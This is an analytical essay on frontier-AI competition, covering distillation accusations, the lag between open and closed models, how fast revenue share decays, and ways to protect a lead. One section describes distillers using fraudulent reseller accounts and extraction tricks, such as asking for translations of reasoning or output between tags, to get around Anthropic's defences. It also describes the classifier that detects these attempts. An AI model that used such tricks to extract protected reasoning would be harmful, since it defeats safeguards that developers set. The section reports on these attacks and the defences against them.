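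Some of the advisory's details fit poorly with the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek took data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, but the agencies' list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but they don't say so. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June, weeks before K3's launch, so that data probably affected only the last stages of K3's training.

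China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound". Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China had also threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models. DeepSeek had addressed an earlier version of the charge in its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1. Its researchers wrote that they had not deliberately trained the underlying model on OpenAI's outputs, but that some of the web pages they collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models. If so, some copying happens without the developer prompting the model being copied.

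The accusers have a lot at stake. Anthropic loses sales when a rival offers something similar for less, and it used its February announcement to argue for export controls on chips, as a memo from Fudan University in Shanghai also points out. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) connected the company's appeal for government help to its plan to sell shares, since investors want to know whether it can defend its lead. Anthropic has also faced complaints about its own training data, and Fortune (2026) discussed its accusations alongside the $1.5 billion it had agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. The US agencies work for a government that is competing with China. None of this makes the accusations false. Anthropic did publish specific counts, but nobody has independently verified them, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of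 US Frontier Models*, an October report from the US think tank SCSP that treats distillation as a serious threat.

### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

Nobody has measured how much of Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that "much of" China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. The US agencies inferred from the size and sophistication of the distillation campaigns that distillation was the core of the Chinese companies' work. But the number of requests a company sends doesn't show how much worse its models would have been without the answers. SCSP acknowledges that Chinese engineers have made real advances and that benchmark scores can't separate these from the effects of distillation.

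A rough calculation suggests that the answer varies by company. If MiniMax got 100 billion tokens from 13 million exchanges, each exchange yielded about 7,700 tokens. At that rate, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would have yielded about 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of what it takes to distil R1. That is too little to explain much of DeepSeek's progress, unless it took far more from other developers' models. The 12.1 million exchanges in July would have yielded about 93 billion tokens, which could have improved a model a good deal.

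The gap between Chinese and American models in 2027 may be a better test of how much distillation matters. Anthropic said in October that its new defences had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 percent. If distillation from Claude is the core of Chinese AI development, and other US developers block it too, the gap should widen. If the gap stays the same, distillation was probably less important than the agencies think.

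### Measurements of the catch-up lag

The developer in the earlier $1 billion example needed a five-month lead to break even. Some published estimates of the real lag are shorter than five months, and others are longer.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average between January 1 and May 28, 2026. It compared them using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date.

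The estimated lag depends heavily on the phrase "not significantly better." Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so on scores alone K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the scores are uncertain by several points, and the two models' ranges overlap heavily. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of repeated calculations on resampled data. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. Its previous estimate of the lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

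Mozilla reached a similar answer from different data. The evaluator METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's results and estimated that open models reached a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. It also found that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so open models would catch up if both trends continued.

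The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a larger gap. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded on May 1 that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used item response theory, a method for comparing students who have sat exams of different difficulty. Each model *i* has an ability *θᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the probability of success is

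*pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))*

CAISI estimated the ability that best fit each model's results, on a scale where every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That difference gives GPT-5.5 about a 93 percent chance of success on a task where V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance.

### Why the estimates differ

DeepSeek's own choice of tests put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Some of CAISI's scores show where the difference comes from:

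| Test | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | Public | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Security challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
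| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |

V4 Pro was close to the others on most of the public tests and far behind on the private and semi-private ones. Public test questions can end up in training data from the internet, and developers can tune a model until its score improves. A developer can't do this as easily with questions it hasn't seen. But secrecy doesn't fully explain the pattern, because the security challenges are public and V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by more there than on any other test in the table. Several of the other public tests are too easy to show how far apart the models are, since every model scores above 90 percent.

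*How far behind are open models?* (2026), from the team behind a machine-learning test called WeirdML, compared the lag between closed and open models on 8 private and 9 public tests. It measured the lag as the time from when a closed model first reached a given score on a test to when an open model did. For example, R1 reached several of o1-preview's scores after 4.3 months. The current lag was about four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. On both sets of tests, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

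Private tests can also exaggerate the gap. Evaluators often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret. A badly configured host makes a model look worse than it is. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, one of the tests counted as private, and has access to most of its problems, so a closed model's score there may be too high. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running V4 Pro on its own servers and still found an eight-month lag.

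Epoch AI's and CAISI's estimates of the gap differ by four months. Epoch AI's stricter rule accounts for two of those months, and differences in the tests probably explain much of the rest. Epoch AI says its estimate may understate the gap because open models tend to do worse on private tests.

Task length should in principle be a better guide, because long tasks expose weaknesses that short questions don't. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on narrow security tasks and by seven on longer ones. Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months is less precise than it looks, because data on open models is scarce and Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction. A reader commenting on *How far behind are open models?* pointed out that METR's last test of a Chinese model, Kimi K2 in November 2025, gave a task length of 58 minutes. That was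 about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier.

The lag also depends on when someone measures it, because it grows each day until a follower releases a better model and then drops suddenly. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which rivals identify each advance and then replicate it. SCSP gives Kimi K3 a score of 158 on Epoch AI's index, about what GPT-5.5 scored at its release in April. On that measure, K3 was less than three months behind when it launched in July.

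A model can also be close behind in one field and far behind in another. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in public rankings of front-end coding (building the parts of websites that users see). But The Decoder, citing official tests, described K3 as well behind the leading US models at exploiting software flaws, and suggested distillation as a possible reason. That is plausible, since a distilled model is best at whatever its developer asked the original model about, but Moonshot may just have prioritized coding. CAISI's estimate of K3's security skills came from a single set of 41 tasks and was very uncertain.

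The lag has been measured most often in cybersecurity. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put it at about four months for security and six overall. AISI estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. These figures don't show a clear trend.

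The evidence suggests that followers need about three to six months to match a leader on well-known tests and six to ten months on unfamiliar or difficult work. These are estimates of past leads, measured by the age of a closed model when an open model matched it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that forecasting how long today's leader will stay ahead depends on assumptions about computing power, talent and how much AI speeds up its own development.

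### Models that the leaders haven't released

Almost all of these measurements compare models that outsiders can use. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low because developers sometimes keep their best models to themselves or give them only to selected customers, for reasons of safety or competition.

CAISI's July assessment gives an idea of how much larger the US lead can be when restricted models are counted, because it included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. GPT-5.5, the better of the two publicly released US models in the comparison, scored 41 percent, and Mythos Preview scored 57 percent. Counting Mythos Preview nearly doubles the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best US model.

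Suppose a developer uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and a rival matches it four months after the release. A published estimate of the lag would be four months. That is the right number for sales, since the developer earns nothing from customers before the release. Rivals also can't start distilling the model until they can send it prompts. But the developer has had the capability to itself for seven months and could have used it for its own research throughout. If the rival also held its model back for a month before releasing it, the real lead was six months.

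## How fast a trained model loses its revenue

A rival that matches the leader's model still has to win over the leader's customers. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) measured how long this takes, using weekly sales on the OpenRouter marketplace. The typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue in twelve weeks and about 96 percent in a year.

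### How a model loses value without wearing out

A delivery van loses value partly because it wears out and partly because newer vans are better. Economic depreciation, the rate at which an asset's earning power falls as it ages, covers both. A trained model doesn't wear out, since it works exactly as it did on the day of its release. It can only become obsolete, which happens when customers can get something better or cheaper elsewhere.

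To measure this, Zhang and colleagues tracked model versions. A version is one fixed set of trained parameters sold under its own name, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are two versions. They rebuilt OpenRouter's sales history from 437 archived copies of its public rankings and from its more recent data feed, then matched it to prices and test scores from Artificial Analysis. Their data cover 358 versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. They calculated a version's revenue as the number of tokens it handled times its list price, and its revenue share as that amount divided by the revenue of all paid versions.

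The industry's standard tests changed a lot over those years, so the researchers combined dozens of test results into one capability score, using a method similar to CAISI's. The score is in standard deviations, a measure of how much the models on sale typically differ.

A version counted as frontier if its score was in the top tenth of those available when it arrived. Its decline was measured from its fourth week, to give customers time to adopt it. The median frontier version lost half its share of OpenRouter's revenue in the next 12 weeks and three quarters in 20. After a year, it had about 4 percent of its fourth-week share left. GPT-4o, for example, peaked at 18 percent of OpenRouter's revenue and had less than 1 percent a year after its launch.

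### Old models keep their prices and lose their customers

Zhang and colleagues also estimated that the price of a model with a given capability, speed and other features fell by 71 percent a year, halving in under seven months. Almost all of the fall came from new versions that offered more for the money. The prices of versions already on sale fell by only 14 percent a year on average. When weighted by use, the average rose by about 11 percent, mostly because the low promotional launch prices of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash later went up.

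Sellers were similarly reluctant to change prices in earlier data. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that sellers changed the price of only 1.8 percent of closed models in a given week, compared with 5.5 percent of open ones. OpenAI made an exception in July 2026 when it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, but its September price cuts came with new models.

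Customers therefore benefit from falling prices mainly by switching to cheaper models. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) attributes 28 percent of the fall in OpenRouter's average price in 2026 to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models and another 33 percent to reuse of stored text.

### Who takes the lost share

To work out where customers went, Zhang and colleagues first estimated how much the alternatives improved each week. They did this by tracking the combined share of versions at least 26 weeks old whose price hadn't changed. They assumed that the appeal of these versions stays constant, so any fall in their combined share must come from better alternatives. They then divided each frontier version's losses among the products that had gained share.

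For the 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year, newer versions from rivals took an average of 84 percent of the lost share, and newer versions from the same developer took 14 percent. When the calculation accounts for some customers' preference for staying with one developer, rivals take 79 percent and the developer's own newer versions take 36 percent. (These add up to more than 100 percent because the same calculation has the old version gaining some appeal of its own.) The figure for rivals drops to 68 percent under another definition of the frontier, and to 53 percent if the yardstick versions have to be a year old. Rivals probably took most of the lost share, but "four fifths" is only a rough estimate.

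Individual launches can look different. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost one for one as use of the new version rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80 percent of OpenRouter's revenue early that year, but lost three quarters of its share within four weeks of the launch. The two studies are compatible, because a successor can take customers in days while rivals' gains build up over a year. Whether a model loses customers to a successor or to a rival matters to its developer, because the developer keeps those who move to its own newer version.

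The effect of rival launches is less clear. A version's revenue share fell by about 23 percent in the four weeks after a comparable rival appeared, but it also fell by about 21 percent in four-week periods without a comparable launch. Better new models also didn't take more revenue from older ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute these results to overlap between launches, since leading versions face a comparable new rival more than once every two weeks and customers take five or six weeks to get halfway through a move. That explanation is reasonable, but the claim that rivals cause the revenue loss still depends on the accounting and the standard it uses.

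The researchers found that old versions declined because applications replaced them with newer ones, not because the applications themselves were shrinking. Replacement accounted for nearly all the decline in records from 277 applications. A new frontier version typically became one of an application's ten most used models within a week of arriving on OpenRouter.

### Why revenue can hold steady while the share collapses

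A model version can lose most of its market share and keep most of its revenue if the market grows fast enough. Suppose a version has 10 percent of a $100 million market and earns $10 million a year. A year later, its share has fallen to 0.8 percent, but the market has grown to $1.2 billion, so the version still earns $9.6 million.

OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, and the median version still on sale at the end earned only 8 percent less than at the start. Taboga found a similar pattern for whole companies. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading US developers handled only 23 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, though their total use was still rising. Because market growth lifts the revenue of old and new versions alike, Zhang and colleagues measure depreciation by market share, which shows how far an old version has fallen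 behind what a new one can earn.

Developers can't count on twelvefold growth in every market. OpenAI's total revenue was growing about threefold a year and Anthropic's about four and a half times. A model version whose market grew at those rates would lose between 67 and 78 percent of its dollar revenue in its first year.

These figures allow a better estimate than the simple lead-time formula, with no sudden date on which the lead ends. If the market doesn't grow, a typical frontier version earns about as much over its whole life as it would in five months at its early rate. If the market grows as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, it earns six to eight months' worth. The developer in the $1 billion example started with a margin of $200 million a month, so it would earn between $960 million and about $1.56 billion, leaving it with anything from a small loss to a good profit.

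Real results vary far more. Zhang and colleagues studied ten closed model versions for which they had a rough estimate of training cost. They calculated that lifetime revenue, at an assumed 60 percent margin, was between 0.1 and 28 times the cost of the final training run, with a median of 2.6. This comparison leaves out the cost of research before the final run.

### A formula for the decline

The study explains the speed of the decline with a standard model of customer choice. If prices and other features are equal, version *i* has the market share

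*sᵢ = e^(θkᵢ) / (e^(θk₁) + e^(θk₂) + … + e^(θkₙ))*

where *k* is a version's capability and *θ* is how strongly customers respond to capability. Zhang and colleagues estimated *θ* at 2.74 by comparing the sales of better and worse versions, with allowances for price, speed and developer. At that value, a version that is one standard deviation better than another has about 15 times its share.

Now suppose that version *i* stays the same while everything else improves by *g* standard deviations a year. The top of the fraction doesn't change. The bottom grows, but only in the part that belongs to other products, which is *1 − sᵢ* of the total. The share therefore shrinks at the rate

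*share decay = θ × (1 − sᵢ) × g*

In words, the decay is the sensitivity of demand to capability, times the part of the market that the version doesn't hold, times the growth of the frontier. The average frontier version had a share of about 1.6 percent in its first year, and the frontier advanced by 1.03 standard deviations a year:

*2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03 = 2.78 log points a year*

Log points measure continuous growth or decline. A loss of 0.69 log points cuts a quantity in half, so a loss of 2.78 in a year halves the version's share about four times, or once every 13 weeks, and leaves it with about 6 percent of its original share. When the researchers measured the loss to other products without using the formula, they got 2.56 log points, which leaves about 8 percent.

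The formula can also roughly estimate how fast a developer would lose market share if it stopped releasing models. If three equal leaders each held 27 percent of the market, one that stopped would lose 2.07 log points in a year, or 87 percent of its share. It would lose share a little more slowly than a single version does, because it has more of the market and faces fewer competitors.

The researchers' estimate of customers' sensitivity to capability fell from about 3.2 before May 2025 to 2.6 afterwards. They suspect this is because customers had concentrated on a few frontier versions that differed little from one another.

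### Programming, role-play and translation

If the formula is right, versions should lose share faster in uses where capability matters more. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a sample of requests that OpenRouter sorts by use. The table shows seven of their twelve categories. Each half-life is for a frontier version's share of the tokens in that category, and the predicted half-lives are converted from the study's weekly rates.

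| Use | Part of classified tokens | Sensitivity to capability (*θ*) | Predicted half-life | Measured half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.7% | 3.03 | 12 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 21.7% | 2.06 | 17 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Science | 10.3% | 1.73 | 18 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Role-play | 9.7% | 2.23 | 18 weeks | 29 weeks |
| Finance | 2.5% | 2.20 | 15 weeks | 19 weeks |
| Translation | 0.9% | 1.83 | 22 weeks | no decline |
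| Trivia | 0.1% | 0.54 | 63 weeks | 37 weeks |

Across all twelve uses, the predictions were about right on average. When the researchers took the sensitivities from earlier data, the predictions were also about right for versions released after May 2025, though with a wide margin of error. That test still used later figures for how fast capability grew. With earlier data alone, the results were too noisy to be useful, so the formula explains past declines better than it forecasts new ones.

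Translation is the clearest case of slow replacement. Customers keep adopting a model version for most of its first year, and in 2026 versions more than a year old still handled 12 percent of translation tokens, compared with 0.2 percent in programming. Demirer and colleagues found that translation users relied on the least capable models of any category and paid only $0.17 per million input tokens in late 2025. Once a cheap model translates well enough, its users have little reason to replace it. Role-play users also adopt and abandon models slowly.

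Programming is an awkward market for the leading AI developers because the customers who pay the most for the best model are also the quickest to leave when a better one appears.

### Customers who don't switch so easily

OpenRouter's customers are mostly application developers who want to be able to switch models. OpenRouter reports that automated agents sent 79 percent of its tokens by November 2026, up from 19 percent a year earlier. The data don't include large companies with negotiated contracts or AI developers' own consumer products, such as ChatGPT.

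Even on OpenRouter, some customers are loyal. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) found in *State of AI* that some groups of early users stayed far longer than later ones. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that applications commonly used several models at once. But according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), only 35.8 percent of applications used two or more models in the latest month of its data, and the median application sent all its tokens to one. Many customers seem to switch from one preferred model to another instead of using several at once.

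Large companies have a mixed record of moving to newer models. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of executives at 100 large companies by the investment firm a16z, which owns part of OpenAI. Three quarters of Anthropic's customers in the survey were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, then its most advanced models. Only 46 percent of OpenAI's customers were using GPT-5.2, and many still used older OpenAI models that "work well enough". A survey by the software company Zapier, reported by Pipeline, suggests that companies underestimate the work of changing AI vendors. In it, 89 percent of leaders thought they could switch within a month, but 58 percent of those who had tried said that the move failed or took far more effort than expected.

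Demirer and colleagues found that when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of Microsoft Azure cloud customers using the other popular models fell immediately and steeply. Those customers could switch to a better model from the same supplier under the same contract, which is much easier than changing vendors.

Consumer products probably retire old versions at least as fast as OpenRouter's customers do, because the developer usually changes the default model on the day of a release. But the developer keeps its users when it does this. So a rate of 96 percent a year probably overstates how fast versions lose share among large companies, and it is weak evidence of how fast a developer loses users of its own app. It applies best to customers a new competitor could hope to win.

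### What the developer keeps

Developing a model also leaves the developer with data, methods, infrastructure and partly trained models that it can use for the next version. Zhang and colleagues treat this accumulated capability as a separate asset that loses value more slowly. They put its depreciation at 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, or roughly 40 to 50 percent, compared with 3.2 log points, or 96 percent, for a single version.

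The lower rate is an estimate of how quickly a developer's lead closed after a release moved the developer ahead of the average of the five leading developers. The estimate is imprecise. The 47 releases that raised a developer's position by at least 0.15 standard deviations give a rate of 0.74, with a 90 percent interval from 0.17 to 1.42. The developer's extra revenue showed no measurable decline within a year, though that result is also uncertain.

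Anthropic is the best example of a developer that kept its position even though its individual models were quickly replaced. It had the highest weekly revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks. Leadership looks less stable when measured in tokens, with Anthropic, Google and xAI each leading at some point in 2025. Token counts give a lot of weight to cheap, heavily used models like Grok Code Fast 1, so revenue is the better guide to who earns the most.

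This supports the argument that a developer's lasting asset is its ability to produce the next model, but it doesn't show that the asset lasts without further spending. Developers in the data kept doing research and releasing new versions while their leads shrank, so the lower rate describes a company that keeps investing. For a developer that stops releasing new versions, the formula's estimate of an 87 percent loss of share in a year is a better guide.

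Much of the spending on model versions only replaces versions that competitors have made obsolete. If that spending grows by 0.5 to 1 log point a year, 14 to 24 cents of each dollar adds to the total value of the versions a developer owns. Spending on longer-lasting capability adds more, but no developer discloses how it divides its budget between versions and longer-lasting capability.

A model version loses most of its commercial value well before its developer retires it. Developers typically keep a version available for 16 months and announce its retirement after about 11. By then, its share has fallen to 2.5 percent of its peak, and it has earned 88 percent of its lifetime revenue. US national accounts assume that software lasts three to five years, which is far too long for a model version.

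### Does competition produce too much investment or too little?

Rapid obsolescence might seem to show that developers spend too much on taking one another's customers. Zhang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. Business stealing makes a better model more attractive to the developer than to society. But a better model also adds to consumer surplus, which the developer ignores when deciding how much to invest. The balance between the two is

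*business stealing ÷ added consumer surplus = (1 − s₀ − s) / (1 − s)*

where *s* is the developer's share and *s₀* is the share of free models and other alternatives that the calculation treats as earning no profit. With *s* at 0.27 and *s₀* at 0.19, the ratio is 0.54 ÷ 0.73, or 0.74. For every dollar of benefit that customers get without paying for it, the developer takes 74 cents of profit from rivals. A small improvement in capability is worth 17 percent more to society than to the developer, so developers invest too little.

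Under the formula's assumptions, the ratio is below 1 whenever any customers use the unprofitable alternatives, and the data only determine how far below. The formula assumes that a better model draws customers from all others in proportion to their shares, that developers set prices to maximise profit, and that rivals don't change their investment plans in response.

Zhang and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions. Using a range of estimates for price sensitivity and profit margins, they got ratios from 0.15 to 0.89. Their main estimate of price sensitivity is questionable because it is so low that it implies developers could earn more simply by raising prices. Other methods gave estimates up to three times higher, but the ratio stayed below 1.

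Another simulation modelled two developers that respond to each other's releases. When a release cost 0.6 percent of the market's annual revenue, each developer released four versions a year. The combined gains of developers and customers would have been highest if each had released six or twelve, depending on the price sensitivity. For release costs between 1 and 3 percent of revenue, the simulation never settled on a stable pattern, so it doesn't show how often competing developers would release.

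The planner in these calculations counts profits, customers' gains and the cost of development, but not harm to anyone else, such as the victims of a cyberattack carried out with a new model. If faster releases make such harm more likely, developers could be moving too fast even if they are investing too little by this measure.

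## Protecting a lead through secrecy, restricted access and law

A typical frontier model loses half its revenue share in about twelve weeks, so delaying rivals even briefly can be worth a lot. In the earlier $1 billion example, holding off a rival for one more month was worth $200 million. A developer can try to delay rivals by hiding how its model works, limiting who can use it, or seeking help from courts and governments.

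### Keeping methods secret

A developer that stops publishing its methods removes the easiest way for rivals to learn them, but rivals can still learn in other ways. Staff still leave, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. Rivals can also see what the finished model does, and DeepSeek matched o1-preview on several tests in about four months despite OpenAI's secrecy.

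Secrecy works worst when several teams are close to the same discovery. Suppose a developer finds a better training method, and each rival would need another 12 months on average to find it alone. Some will be luckier than others. If they work independently, and each is equally likely to succeed in any month, the average wait until the first rival succeeds is

*expected lead = 12 months ÷ number of rivals*

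The secret lasts a year with one rival and two months with six. If rivals could copy a published method in two months anyway, keeping it secret from six of them doesn't delay the first one to get it. Secrecy still delays the other five, but one equally good competitor can be enough to start a price war.

Rival developers read the same papers and get new chips at about the same time, so their discoveries tend to come close together. They also all learn from a leader's release which idea to pursue. A method that needs unusual data or a very large number of chips is easier to keep exclusive, because few others have the means to find it.

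Secrecy also slows the developer down. Outsiders can't correct its mistakes, some researchers prefer employers that let them publish, and staff who know only their own part of a project may not realise that a colleague has already solved their problem. A rule that delays both rivals and the developer's own next model by a month doesn't extend the developer's lead.

### Guarding the weights

Model weights are easier to guard than methods, because an employee can remember a method after leaving but cannot memorize the weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each.

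Suppose a developer with a closed model of that size lets each server send out at most 100 kilobytes a second. That is enough for roughly 25,000 tokens of text a second, but copying the weights through one server would take about 324 days. By then the model would have lost most of its commercial value. A thief who controlled 300 servers could copy a different part of the weights from each and finish in about a day, so the developer also has to watch traffic across all its servers.

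Restricting access to a model's weights slows down researchers, who want to use them for experiments, and can lose sales. Large customers may want the model hosted by their own cloud provider, which adds another place to steal it from. It is hard to tell how well such security works, since a successful theft may go unnoticed. Securing the weights also doesn't stop rivals from learning from the model's answers.

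### Defences against distillation

A developer can't hide its model's answers from paying customers, but it can try to identify rivals posing as ordinary customers. In February, Anthropic said it looked for accounts that shared payment methods, sent similar prompts or followed the same timetable. It also tightened checks on educational, security research and startup accounts, which fraudsters exploited most.

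Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the Chinese developers went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. These early defences didn't stop the distillation. Anthropic later attributed 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba alone.

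Anthropic's newer defences concentrate on Claude's reasoning, the text the model writes while working towards an answer, because training on it can produce a stronger model than training on summaries of it. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports an Anthropic experiment that compared the two. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on the software test SWE-bench Verified. A model trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent, failing about 44 percent more often.

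Anthropic now restricts what customers can do with its models' reasoning. On Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, customers with accounts opened after August 31 can't edit the record of an earlier exchange. Editing had let distillers return repeatedly to the same point and try new ways to extract the protected text. Older Claude models also can't read the newer models' reasoning.

Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier, a program that sorts requests into acceptable and suspicious ones, to detect attempts to get around these restrictions. It has caught users asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language or to write it out between particular tags. Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits, and since September 24 Anthropic has charged for requests that the classifier blocks. The company has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start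 of a campaign.

### What a cut of 90 to 99 percent means

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports "early evidence" that, overall, distillers now harvest around 90 to 99 percent less data. Nobody outside the company has checked this figure, which Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) traces to Anthropic's own estimates of how many reasoning tokens distillers extract on its platform.

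The figure would fall if a distiller gave up on the reasoning and collected only finished answers, or found a disguise Anthropic couldn't detect, but the distiller would still be learning from Claude. The experiment with summaries suggests that partial information is still useful, though the published scores omit the student's result before training, so they can't show how much of the benefit the student lost.

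MiniMax's campaign may have collected 100 billion tokens. A 90 percent cut, the low end of the range, would still leave a campaign of that size with 10 billion, more than twice the roughly 4 billion needed to distil R1. A 99 percent cut, the high end, would leave it with 1 billion, about a quarter of what is needed. This comparison is crude because not all of MiniMax's tokens were reasoning and a stronger model may take more text to copy.

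It is also too early to know whether the defences will last. The rule about editing was six weeks old when Anthropic published its results. Anthropic acknowledges it hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to beat the full set of defences. Accounts opened before the cut-off may still allow editing, which would make them valuable to resellers.

These measures also burden legitimate customers. Anthropic puts the classifier's false alarm rate below 0.1 percent, but a developer that received 100 million legitimate requests a day could still wrongly block up to 100,000 of them, and customers would have to pay for the blocked requests. Some customers have also had to rewrite software that relied on editing earlier exchanges.

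Anthropic also gave up what it called meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At Opus 4.6's price of $25 per million output tokens, a trillion tokens would bring in $25 million, and probably much less because most traffic is input tokens, which are cheaper. Giving up that revenue is worthwhile if it gains Anthropic an extra month, which was worth $200 million in the earlier example.

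Distillers can turn to a less protected model, as Anthropic warns. If the next best model is nearly as good, they lose little by switching, and the developer that turned them away loses revenue without gaining much of a lead. Defences against distillation are therefore worth most when a developer is well ahead or when all the leading developers adopt them. But each developer has a reason to leave the expense to the others, because blocking distillers means losing paying customers.

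### Selling a model or keeping it

A developer could protect its lead by not selling its model. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a discussion paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) count internal use as one of four markets for advanced AI, alongside businesses, consumers and governments. A company might use a private model to write the code for its next one, design drugs or target advertising. If the model was good at picking shares, trading on its advice could earn more than selling access to it. DeepSeek started as a side project of a trading firm.

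Selling a model brings in revenue that can pay for the next one. It also shows developers what customers want, which they are not very good at guessing. Gertz and Kilcrease note that the success of ChatGPT and of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, apparently surprised the companies that made them. OpenAI's video app Sora was an early hit but failed when its computing costs exceeded its revenue.

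Suppose a developer can earn $200 million a month by selling a model until a rival matches it. Rivals will catch up in five months if it sells the model, because they can study and distil it, and in eight months if it doesn't. The developer can use the model for its own work in either case. Selling earns it $1 billion, while withholding gives it three more months in which nobody else has the capability. Withholding is better only if each of those months is worth more than $333 million.

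That is a high bar if the model mainly saves work for the developer's own staff. A company that spends $100 million a month on salaries can't save $333 million a month by automating them. The bar is easier to meet if the model can make large trading profits or speed up the company's research enough to extend its lead.

A developer that is far ahead can also sell a weaker model at a high price and keep the best one for itself. It gives up the premium customers would have paid for the better model, but rivals can distil only the weaker one.

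Exclusive use is most valuable in contests where one side's gain is another's loss. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, tested this with the Minority Game, in which players repeatedly choose one of two sides and those on the less crowded side win. It is a rough imitation of a market in which a trade pays best when few others make it. In their theory, better models lose their edge once their share of the players passes

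*f\* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)*

Here *ε* measures how predictable the weaker players are, and *q* is the probability that a better model correctly chooses against them. If weaker players choose one side 60 percent of the time (*ε* = 0.1) and better models respond correctly 80 percent of the time (*q* = 0.8), the better models lose their advantage when a quarter of the players have one. Beyond that point, too many of them choose the same side, and they lose.

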